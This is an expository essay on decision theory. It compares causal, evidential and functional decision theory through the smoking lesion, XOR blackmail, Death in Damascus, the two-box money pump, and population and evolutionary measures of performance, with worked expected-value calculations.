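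Yudkowsky had earlier made a different argument, that only a timeless agent can check its predictions about an action by trying it. If a timeless agent takes both boxes once out of curiosity, it finds what it expected. A causal agent who expects an empty box thinks that taking only that box would leave it with nothing. But if it takes only that box out of curiosity, an accurate predictor will have foreseen this and filled the box.

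He also gave the causal theorist's answer, that a test is proper only if a force the predictor couldn't foresee presses the button. The box would then be empty, as the causal agent expected. Each side's test assumes that side's way of supposing an act, so neither test should persuade the other side. Yudkowsky conceded that experience can't refute any of the three theories, because they disagree only about the consequences of acts the agent doesn't perform.

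An obvious objection to FDT is that nobody can control what a mathematical function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal agent in a deterministic world can't control its physical act in that sense either. But the two cases differ, because a hardware fault could make Emmy's hand reach for the other box, whereas no fault could change what a fixed function returns for a given input. Yudkowsky answered that while Emmy is deliberating, she doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible. A causal agent facing a perfect predictor, by contrast, imagines the predictor making a mistake, which the agent already knows can't happen.

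Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT still lacks a theory of *counterlogicals*, conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible, and a measure of how similar two algorithms are. Such a measure is needed to determine how far a prediction varies with Emmy's output when the predictor runs only a rough approximation of her. In Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the dependencies are part of the problem description. An embedded agent would have to discover them itself, and MacDermott and colleagues note that nobody can yet say how, even in principle.

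## The smoking lesion and XOR blackmail, where an act is only a sign

An act can be evidence for something that it neither causes nor helps to compute. The *smoking lesion*, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Skyrms, is the standard test of whether such evidence should count.

### One cause of both smoking and cancer

The smoking lesion problem imagines a world where smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them inclined to smoke and separately causes cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking doesn't know whether she has the lesion and can't do anything about it. According to *Smoking Lesion*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, the usual wording is needlessly confusing, and a version about toxoplasmosis may be clearer. Everitt and colleagues use an example of that kind, about a parasite and a kitten.

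Suppose that smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and that cancer costs her 1,000,000. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. The lesion is present in 80% of smokers and 20% of other people. An evidential agent that applies these figures to itself gets

Smoke: 1,000 − 0.8 × 1,000,000 = −799,000

Refrain: −0.2 × 1,000,000 = −200,000

It therefore refrains. A causal agent starts with some credence p that it has the lesion, and intervening on its act leaves p unchanged:

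Smoke: 1,000 − p × 1,000,000

Refrain: −p × 1,000,000

Smoking is better by 1,000 whatever p is. An FDT agent instead sets the output of its decision function. The lesion doesn't compute that function, so p again stays the same and the agent smokes.

The evidential and causal calculations are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with refraining in place of one-boxing and smoking in place of two-boxing. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike. Since refraining seems plainly wrong, causal theorists conclude that one-boxing is wrong too.

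Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a thought experiment about binding commitments. Suppose a causal agent can commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her prediction, or to not smoking before any cancer develops. It would make the first commitment, which raises its chance of winning the million, but not the second, which does nothing for its health. So Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ even by causal standards, although this doesn't show that an agent already facing the boxes should take only one.

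The smoking lesion also weakens the argument that evidential agents end up better off. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the problem as ordinary confounding, a correlation that comes from a common cause. He proposes judging a decision theory by what would happen if an outside intervention made a whole population follow it. If half the population has the lesion, people lose 500,000 on average when everyone refrains and 499,000 when everyone smokes. In the original population, where some people smoke and others don't, non-smokers are 599,000 better off on average than smokers, even though making everyone refrain would only take away the pleasure of smoking.

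### The tickle defence

Many evidential theorists deny that their theory recommends refraining from smoking. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz describes their usual reply, the *tickle defence*, which Ahmed endorses. The defence holds that the lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and that the agent can notice this urge (the "tickle") before she decides.

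In an invented example, half of 800 people have the lesion. The lesion affects smoking only through the urge to smoke. Of the people with the urge, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it.

| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Have the urge | 360 people, 315 with the lesion | 40 people, 35 with the lesion |
| Lack the urge | 40 people, 5 with the lesion | 360 people, 45 with the lesion |
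| Everyone | 400 people, 320 with the lesion | 400 people, 80 with the lesion |

Across the whole population, 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, as before. But among people with the urge, 87.5% of both groups have it. An agent who notices her urge therefore already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. The urge *screens off* her act from the lesion. For her, smoking has a news value of −874,000 and refraining −875,000, so EDT recommends smoking.

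Ellery Eells developed this defence, and Jeffrey proposed a related test called *ratification*. An act passes if the agent still prefers it once she is confident that she has decided on it. Suppose that deciding to refrain has lowered her credence in the lesion to 0.2. Smoking would now gain her 1,000 without changing that credence, so refraining fails the test. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger presents Jeffrey and Eells as trying to show that an evidential agent can respond to causal concerns while deliberating.

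These methods may bring EDT too close to CDT for some evidential theorists. Yudkowsky and Soares note that both methods can make an evidential agent take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Once the agent knows that it has decided to one-box, it already expects a full box, so taking the other box as well appears to add $1,000. An evidential theorist who wants to smoke and one-box therefore needs self-knowledge to screen off the lesion but not the prediction. This is possible if the predictor can distinguish between two people who feel exactly the same inclinations, because each person's act then provides evidence about the prediction that introspection did not.

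### Statistics about other people

Even an agent that can't notice its urges may have no reason to apply the smoking statistics to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if everyone in the population followed EDT and believed the figures, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not correlate with the lesion. The figures can be accurate only if other people decide in a different way. An agent that knew about this difference would not treat those people's choices as evidence about its own case.

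In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version, the lesion determines whether the agent's utility function gives smoking a positive or a slightly negative value, and the agent can't tell which. Eells had objected that such ignorance of one's own desires is contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and although FDT gives the answer they want, they recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Counterfactuals smoking lesion vs Newcomb's* makes a similar complaint about FDT, arguing that a procedure with a built-in disposition to smoke is no longer FDT but some other theory that can operate while uncertain about its own dispositions. Joyce's Murder Lesion problem has the same weakness. As Soares and Levinstein describe it, a lesion gives people the nerve to shoot a despot but makes their hands shake so that they miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion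 shoot, compared with one in ten without it. These rates apply to people whose choice depends on their nerve rather than their decision theory.

The correlation could still arise among evidential agents if the lesion bypassed their reasoning. Suppose that half of the agents have the lesion and that, one time in a hundred, it takes over and makes them smoke. Nobody smokes deliberately, so every smoker has the lesion. Smoking then has a news value of −999,000 and refraining about −497,500, so the agents refrain, as in the cosmic-ray example. An agent that could tell a deliberate choice from a takeover would smoke, because deliberate smoking would not be a sign of the lesion.

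### Robots that do not know what they like

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Demski tried to build a version in which the correlation arises among agents that all follow EDT and reason without interference. The agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs, and the other combines them with the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each act. The first part has no access to the utility function or the calculation. The robot therefore chooses by its own tastes without knowing what they are, which blocks the tickle defence.

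Half the robots enjoy smoking, which is worth 10 to them. For the rest, smoking is worth −1, because cigarettes cost money. Being destroyed is worth −100 to every robot. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every robot that enjoys smoking, whether or not it smokes. Each robot knows everything about this situation except which kind it is. The robots also explore by smoking at random with a small probability ε.

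If the smoke-lovers smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of being one, and they would have every reason to smoke. But if they all smoked on purpose, smoking would mean almost certain destruction, and they would stop. They settle between these extremes. By the formula that a commenter derived, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others when there are equal numbers of each. A robot that smokes then has a 0.6 chance of being a smoke-lover, while one that refrains has a chance of almost exactly 0.5. For an evidential smoke-lover, the two acts are equally good:

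Smoke: 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50

Refrain: −0.5 × 100 = −50

The evidential smoke-lover therefore almost never smokes, although refraining doesn't protect it. A causal smoke-lover puts its chance of destruction at 0.5 whether or not it smokes. It values smoking at −40 and refraining at −50, so it smokes and gets 10 more than the evidential one.

Demski also argued that choosing a policy in advance would not help, because the robots have no useful earlier, more ignorant state to return to. He tentatively concluded that EDT and CDT agree for an ideal agent that can condition on every input to its decision, as they do for the smoker who notices her urge. On this view, an agent that can't see some of those inputs may wrongly treat its act as evidence about them, and CDT removes the correlations that would disappear if the agent knew more about itself.

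However, the same kind of robot can make CDT go wrong. A commenter proposed payoffs under which smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 if the hunter is going to destroy it and −90 otherwise, while refraining gives 0. The other robots get −100 from smoking in either case and so never smoke. A robot that smokes must therefore be a smoke-lover, and the hunter will destroy it. An evidential smoke-lover works this out, values smoking at 10 and smokes. A causal one thinks that it has only an even chance of being a smoke-lover:

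0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

It refrains and misses the 10. Another commenter defended the causal choice as correct for a robot that can't tell what it is. Demski found the case strong and suggested a rule to handle both problems. The commenter then checked the numbers, and Demski conceded that the rule failed.

The commenter who proposed the counter-case argued that both results arise because the robots use a smoke-lover's tastes even when they consider the possibility that they are not smoke-lovers. If each robot instead valued each possibility by the tastes it would have in that case, smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers would make the same calculation, and a robot's choice would be no evidence of which kind it was. In Demski's original version, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining −50, so evidential and causal robots would all smoke. Demski agreed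 that the robots are badly designed, though he thought them a fair model of one way in which people are ignorant of their own values. EDT does go wrong in this case, but the case depends on an unusual kind of self-ignorance that can also mislead a causal agent.

### A letter about termites

Soares and Levinstein prefer a case in which the agent can know her own mind perfectly. In *XOR blackmail*, which Soares and Fallenstein devised, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both. ("XOR" means "exclusive or".) The letter explains all this. Yudkowsky objects in *Termite dilemma* that this isn't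 what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor did not put the termites there and makes no threat.

If the predictor never errs, there are four possibilities:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent disposed to pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Agent disposed to refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. Before any letter arrives, the expected losses are

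Disposed to pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Disposed to refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Payers have termites exactly as often as refusers do. Among 10,000 homeowners who would pay, the predictor collects $9.9 million from the 9,900 without termites. Among 10,000 who would refuse, she writes only to the 100 with termites and collects nothing.

An evidential agent who has received the letter pays, because she reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't remove termites and refusing saves her $1,000 however likely she thinks the rumour is to be true.

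An FDT agent also refuses. Setting her output to "pay" changes the cases in which the letter comes but not the probability of termites, so she compares an expected loss of $10,990 if she pays with $10,000 if she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the causal and FDT agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each agent receives the letter and refuses, which means that her house has termites. The causal agent thinks that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent thinks that the letter would not have come.

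The tickle defence can't help the evidential agent here, because the correlation doesn't come from a hidden cause of her motives. Termites and her willingness to pay are unrelated, but both affect whether the letter comes, so its arrival links them. In the same way, two separate coin tosses become linked for someone who learns that exactly one landed heads. Ratification doesn't help either. The letter is true whatever she finally does, so even after deciding to pay, she would take a switch to refusing as a sign of termites.

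The evidence in XOR blackmail is also accurate, unlike the smoking statistics. Even if everyone followed EDT and paid, anyone who received the letter and refused would have termites.

Nor does the result depend on a perfect predictor. Suppose that she foresees the agent's response correctly 99% of the time. An agent who receives the letter and pays then has about a 0.0001 chance of termites. For an agent who refuses, the chance is one half, because a mistaken prediction in a sound house is as likely as a correct one in an infested house:

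P(termites | letter, refuses) = (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.5

Paying has an expected loss of about $1,100 and refusing $500,000, so the evidential agent still pays.

### Accepting the result, or committing in advance

One reply defends paying. Among people who have received the letter from a perfect predictor, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. Ahmed's main argument for one-boxing makes the same sort of comparison. Opponents can answer that the predictor writes to refusers only if they have termites, so refusers with letters lose more because of how she selected them. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better both among people facing the boxes and in the population as a whole. In XOR blackmail, payers do better among people with letters, but refusers do better in the population as a whole. An evidential theorist who pays has to explain why only the comparison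 among people with letters matters.

Lewis charged that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and so commends the ostrich as rational. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) accept the charge but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it, because theories other than EDT also favour one-boxing. XOR blackmail illustrates the charge better. An agent who knows that she would pay if she got the letter would be willing to spend up to $990 beforehand to have someone stop it from reaching her, although this would do nothing about termites.

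The charge that EDT manages the news may not be decisive. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that a strong feeling about what to do in a puzzle is not itself a reason to do it. He traces the feeling that one should smoke to the principle that decisions are not about managing the news. But he also feels that he should cooperate with his twin because their choices must match, and this looks like managing the news too. He thinks he might come to accept news management if the independent arguments for EDT are strong enough and nobody can explain, without appealing to news, why the logical link justifies cooperating. FDT offers such an explanation by identifying the agent with her algorithm, but DiGiovanni objects to adopting that picture of oneself merely because it gives the desired answer in the twin case.

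An evidential theorist can also agree that it is better to be someone who refuses, and say that the agent should have committed to refusing earlier. Before the predictor investigates, the news that she will refuse any such letter is better by $990 than the news that she will pay, so EDT recommends the commitment. Demski therefore holds that XOR blackmail gives no reason to prefer CDT to EDT if agents of both kinds choose their policies in advance.

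This answers the case against updateless EDT but not the case against ordinary EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent who already has the letter will refuse only if her credence that she will pay is zero, because then she can't evaluate paying at all. They cite Joyce's objection that a theory of rational choice shouldn't need somebody else to find the best act and convince the agent that she will perform it. A commitment she makes herself avoids this objection, but she has to make it before the prediction. In a variant where a mathematical proof replaces the letter, it is less clear that she ever had an earlier chance to commit.

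## Whether causal choosers lose money, and whether that counts against them

Evidential agents lose money to XOR blackmail, while causal agents refuse to pay. Other predictors can exploit causal agents, sometimes by selling them things the agents expect to regret buying.

### Death in Damascus

The oldest of these cases comes from Gibbard and Harper, and Soares and Levinstein give a version with numbers. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday Death predicted which city she would be in, and he will go there whatever she now decides. She knows he is a perfect predictor. She dies if they are in the same city, and she values survival at $1,000.

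Let p be her credence that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, her options have these values:

Stay: (1 − p) × $1,000

Flee: p × $1,000 − $1

Because Death never errs, p is also her credence that she will stay. If she is 90% sure of staying, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so she should flee. But as she becomes more confident that she will flee, she also becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, until staying has the higher expected value. CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem at any credence, but here its recommendation reverses whenever she becomes confident that she will follow it, so neither act is ratifiable.

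An FDT agent doesn't have this problem. If she sets the output of her decision function to "stay", she and Death are both in Damascus and she gets nothing. If she sets it to "flee", they are both in Aleppo and she has also lost $1. She therefore stays. An evidential agent reaches the same figures by conditioning, so she stays too.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Some causal theorists reply that the traveller has not finished deliberating. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both build on a model by Skyrms, in which an agent's evaluation of her options is further evidence about what she will do. Soares and Levinstein describe Joyce's version. The traveller starts out 90% sure of staying and calculates that fleeing is better. Since she considers herself rational, this result should make her more confident that she will flee, and so more confident that Death is in Aleppo. She updates her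 credences and calculates again. If she adjusts gradually, without jumping to certainty, she arrives at an equilibrium where the two options are equally good:

(1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000 − $1, so p = 0.5005

An agent who acts before reaching equilibrium ignores freely available evidence. At equilibrium, Joyce permits either act, and also permits her to choose between them by tossing a coin of any bias. Arntzenius thinks that CDT then tells her only what to believe about her choice, not which choice is rational.

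This gives a sensible result in a case by Andy Egan. Someone can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she very much wants to live. The more she leans towards pressing it, the more she expects it to kill her. She ends her deliberation almost certain that she won't press it, which Soares and Levinstein accept as close to right.

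At equilibrium in Damascus, the traveller values each option at $499.50, about half the value of her life, although she knows that she will die whichever she takes. Soares and Levinstein assume that she decides by tossing a mental coin whose bias matches her credences. Death can predict how the coin will land, but she can't. Just under half the time, she pays $1 to go to Aleppo and dies there.

Ahmed's Random Coin case makes the loss larger. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 the traveller can buy an indeterministic coin and flip it to pick her city. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin but not how it lands. Buying it raises her chance of surviving from zero to one half, so evidential and FDT agents value the purchase at $499 and the other options at $0. A causal agent in equilibrium thinks that going to either city already gives her an even chance. She values each city at $500 and the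 coin at $499, so she doesn't buy it.

Soares and Levinstein accept that another version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they devised a case that no standard version can avoid. In it, the traveller can reach either city for free, but she can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to speak with the gods, which she values at $1,501.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
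|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Olympus is worse than either city in every column, so a causal agent goes to one of the cities, meets Death and gets nothing. Evidential and FDT agents climb the mountain and get $500. But a causal theorist can defend going to a city in the same way as two-boxing. Death is already on Olympus when the climber arrives, so she would have got $1,000 by going to either city instead. Someone who finds that defence convincing in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to abandon it here.

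### Two boxes for a dollar each

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent wins less than it might have but loses nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a case where it would lose money it could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no way of randomising that she can't foresee.

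| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys Box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| He buys Box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

At least one box is full in every row. The buyer's credence that Box 1 is full and his credence that Box 2 is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. A causal agent can't affect what is in the boxes, so it values that box at

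0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, and it buys a box. But the seller is right three times out of four, so the box he buys is full only a quarter of the time:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Evidential and FDT agents use the second calculation for both boxes and keep their money.

The causal buyer knows all this. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. Deliberating further doesn't help him, because the first calculation holds for any credences he might have, including those he finally settles on.

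So far the buyer loses only on average, and the two sides disagree about which averages matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice that turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, for a sale on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday, so he has to forecast his own choice as he would any other event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20 to avoid the sale. He would have lost nothing if he had refused both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. An evidential agent who knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the guaranteed loss comes from how CDT chooses on Tuesday.

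### How a causal theorist might answer

The seller only needs to predict the buyer better than chance, which weakens the reply a causal theorist could make, that no one can predict such a buyer. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then thinks at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, while the seller pays out $0.945 on average for each dollar she takes. People are often that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Someone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, and it would be odd to conclude that such a program cannot follow CDT.

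The buyer would make money if he could toss a coin that the seller couldn't foresee. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better-looking box, so it allows him to randomise only when the two boxes look equally good. The seller can also discourage him by emptying both boxes whenever she sees a coin toss, so that tossing a coin causes him to lose money. He then goes back to choosing a box deliberately, and she profits from his choice again.

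A defender of CDT could also accept the predictions but argue that the offer is an irrelevant test, like driving a car underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect few decision theorists to accept this argument, since the offer closely resembles the problem that is supposed to show CDT's merits.

Another defence of the Monday payment is that agents often judge a choice differently at different times. A causal agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examines it, yet it takes both boxes afterwards. Most decision theorists don't consider this a compelling objection to CDT. An evidential agent changes its mind in a similar way if it sees inside the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that both agents change their minds because something happens in between. The causal agent loses its influence over the opaque box, and the evidential agent's choice stops being evidence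 about what the box contains. Nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer disagrees with his later self only because CDT treats the choice he is making now differently from one he will make later.

A modified CDT might carry out on Tuesday the policy it would have chosen on Monday. This prevents the certain loss but not the loss on the single offer, which has no earlier choice to go back to. It also makes the theory depend on irrelevant details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If the agent follows the policy it would have chosen on Thursday, it takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, it would have no reason to go back to Thursday and might take both boxes.

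The modification that keeps most of CDT replaces the buyer's single credence with a range of credences, including some on which Box 1 is probably empty and some on which Box 2 is. He judges each option by the credence that makes it look worst. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $1,000 better at every credence, so he still takes both boxes. The drawback is that he no longer simply maximises expected utility. Some philosophers also hold that a rational agent should always accept one of two complementary bets, and he refuses both boxes, which are roughly such a pair.

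Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That seems right for the usual version of the theory, in which an agent has one precise credence and makes one choice at a time. But the offer doesn't show that taking two boxes is wrong, since an agent following a version of CDT with imprecise credences would take both boxes and still refuse the offer.

### A bet about the past

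Ahmed's Betting on the Past doesn't need a predictor. Suppose an agent is certain that its world is deterministic, so that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

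The agent can't affect the past, so a causal theorist may apply dominance. Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. But if the agent takes Bet 1, the past caused it to do so, so P is false and it loses $1. If it takes Bet 2, P is true and it wins $1. The agent can know all this in advance. Dominance favours Bet 1 only because it compares the two possible outcomes with two impossible ones, winning $10 on Bet 1 and losing $10 on Bet 2.

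In most versions of Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can say that the predictor might be wrong. There is no similar room for error when a past state causes the choice. An evidential agent takes Bet 2, because if it learned that it had taken that bet, it would also learn that it had won. An FDT agent can arguably also take Bet 2 without thinking that it controls the distant past. Whether a given arrangement of matter causes the agent to take Bet 2 depends partly on the output of the program stored in it, so P may depend on that output even if the arrangement stays fixed.

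Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, examines Selective Causal Decision Theory, a causal reply by Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson. The theory is meant to avoid Ahmed's counterexamples, fit with a kind of compatibilism about predetermined choices, and recommend taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. Solomon thinks it does well on the first two aims but has several worries about the third.

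A cruder rule shows why the aims conflict. Under this rule, the agent ignores every combination of act and state that she knows to be impossible, so she would choose Bet 2 in Ahmed's case. But if Newcomb's predictor could not be wrong, she would also ignore the combinations of one-boxing with an empty box and two-boxing with a full one. She would then compare only $1,000,000 for one box with $1,000 for two, and would take one box. A causal theorist therefore needs a principled reason to ignore impossible combinations in Ahmed's case but not in Newcomb's.

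### "Why aren't you rich?"

People put this question to causal theorists long before anyone devised the two-box offer. Lewis gave the usual reply, that the predictor rewards irrationality. She gave the million to people whom she expected to choose badly, so it is no surprise that they are richer. A typical two-boxer found only $1,000 on the table and took all of it. A typical one-boxer found $1,001,000 and left $1,000 behind. (If Neal is right that a chooser might be the predictor's simulation, causal agents facing a nearly perfect predictor get the million too.)

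Lewis's reply has some merit, because no theory can earn the most in every problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that for any decision theory, one can invent a problem that pays agents for following a different one. But Newcomb's predictor pays for a choice, whichever theory led to it. Calling that payment a reward for irrationality presupposes that one-boxing is irrational. Lewis's reply therefore shows how a two-boxer can consistently accept being poorer, but it gives a one-boxer no reason to switch.

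The two-box offer is harder to explain away, because the seller doesn't pay anyone for being irrational and people who refuse her offer leave with what they brought. A causal theorist can still say that people who refuse miss an opportunity, because if the seller correctly predicted a refusal, both boxes contained $3 and buying either would have gained $2.

Yet this defence is weaker than it was for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. There, Nozick's friend, who can see into the opaque box, would advise taking both boxes whatever it contained, so an agent can follow the advice without hearing it. In the two-box offer, the friend's advice would depend on which box was full, and a buyer who hasn't heard it usually picks the wrong one. The offer also matters more in practice, because anyone who can predict causal agents has a financial reason to sell them boxes, whereas nobody profits by giving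 away millions as Newcomb's predictor does.

### Good acts and good dispositions

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that whether FDT agents do better than causal ones depends on what one compares. In one of his examples, a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet. She is very good, though not perfect, at predicting how people will react, and he knows he will never be in such a situation again. A causal agent pays and avoids ruin, whereas an FDT agent refuses and is ruined. Among people already being blackmailed, causal agents do far better. But blackmailers will usually leave known FDT agents alone, so FDT agents may do better over a lifetime.

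Schwarz accepts that the lifetime comparison matters to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. He denies that it determines what the man should do once the blackmailer has arrived, because by then the man can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. The philosopher William MacAskill has criticised FDT along similar lines. A causal theorist can judge both acts and dispositions by their effects, and conclude that the best disposition is to one-box but the best act in front of the boxes is still to take both.

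FDT's defenders reject this separation because they think an agent need not treat its disposition as fixed while it chooses an act. Comparing lifetime success can't settle the dispute, because a causal theorist can agree about which disposition earns more and still deny that an agent should act on that disposition.

Schwarz adds that even an engineer would not always build an FDT agent, because somebody might set out to punish FDT agents and give causal agents excellent options. *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, replying to another of his cases in which FDT seems to lose, objects that a fair test should give both theories the same payoffs and probabilities. This rules out cases where someone punishes agents for their theory. But Newcomb's problem passes the test only if "the same probabilities" means the same chance of a correct prediction, because one-boxers and two-boxers have different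 chances of a full box.

An engineer could also get some of FDT's benefits by changing what the agent wants. A twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma who cares as much about the other player's payoff as her own will cooperate for purely causal reasons. A blackmailer won't approach a man he knows is so proud that he would rather see them both ruined than give in. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others. This agent would still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem practically never arises. His proposal weakens the claim that cooperation requires a new decision theory, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't change the agent's goals.

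### Making everyone follow one theory

Sjölander complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. His own measure, the average utility if everyone followed the theory, is meant for a policy-maker who could bring that about through education or regulation:

Score of d = E[utility | do(everyone follows theory d)]

Sjölander assumes that agents correctly estimate the quantity they maximise under their theory, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. From these assumptions he proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT or any other theory that recommends the same act to everyone. He also proves that *personal decision theory*, which he introduces, scores at least as well as any theory at all. Its followers maximise their own utility under each act, whereas followers of CDT, as he defines it, maximise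 the population's average. Suppose that smoking is better for 60% of people and worse for the other 40%, and that the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Under CDT everyone smokes and the average is 0.6, while under personal decision theory it is 1.

The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because a follower of personal decision theory whose estimates are correct knows exactly what each act would bring her, and nobody can improve on that. Many causal theorists would also say that CDT already tells an agent to use what she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have always understood it this way. An evidential theorist can object to the first result too, because it relies on statistics about the existing population. As with smoking, those statistics may no longer hold once everybody follows EDT.

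In Newcomb's problem, the assumption that a theory works only through acts can fail, because the theory an agent follows may influence the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which making everyone follow CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Causal agents always collect the extra $1,000, but they are less likely by Δ to find the million. On average,

CDT's score − EDT's score = $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000

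CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, teaching people a new decision theory doesn't change her predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If she can read the new theory in people's brains and stays 99% accurate, Δ is 0.98 and EDT does better by $979,000. Personal decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, and it scores the same as CDT if the predictor treats followers of the two theories alike.

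The measure makes the argument about dispositions precise, but it doesn't show that we should judge dispositions rather than acts. The policy-maker intervenes before the prediction, when even a causal agent would want to become a one-boxer. The score is also the expected result of an intervention, so it applies the causal standard to theories instead of acts. Sjölander's framework assumes that agents act independently of each other, so it doesn't cover the twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

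### Letting the theories compete

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) reports simulations in which agents competed over many generations. In the main experiment, 10,000 agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas in random pairs. Mutual cooperation gave each player 7 and mutual defection gave each 4, while a defector facing a cooperator got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents always defected, as causal agents would, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before each game, every agent received a signal that correctly identified its opponent's type 90% of the time. With these numbers, an FDT agent cooperates only if the signal identifies its opponent as another FDT agent, because their choices are not likely enough to match otherwise.

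In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 per game, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. After each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, and removed another 1%, favouring low scorers. It also changed the types of 0.1% at random. FDT agents took over, even when causal agents started with a large majority, although in that case they needed the random changes, without which the shares stayed at around nine to one. When the signal was correct 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than causal ones. They began to take over when it was correct about 65% of the time.

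Topper ran a similar contest with Newcomb's problem, using two transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor with 99% accuracy. An FDT agent takes one box even when it sees that both are full. It could expect 9,910 per game, compared with 1,100 for a causal agent. FDT agents quickly took over. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT agents took over in three of six runs.

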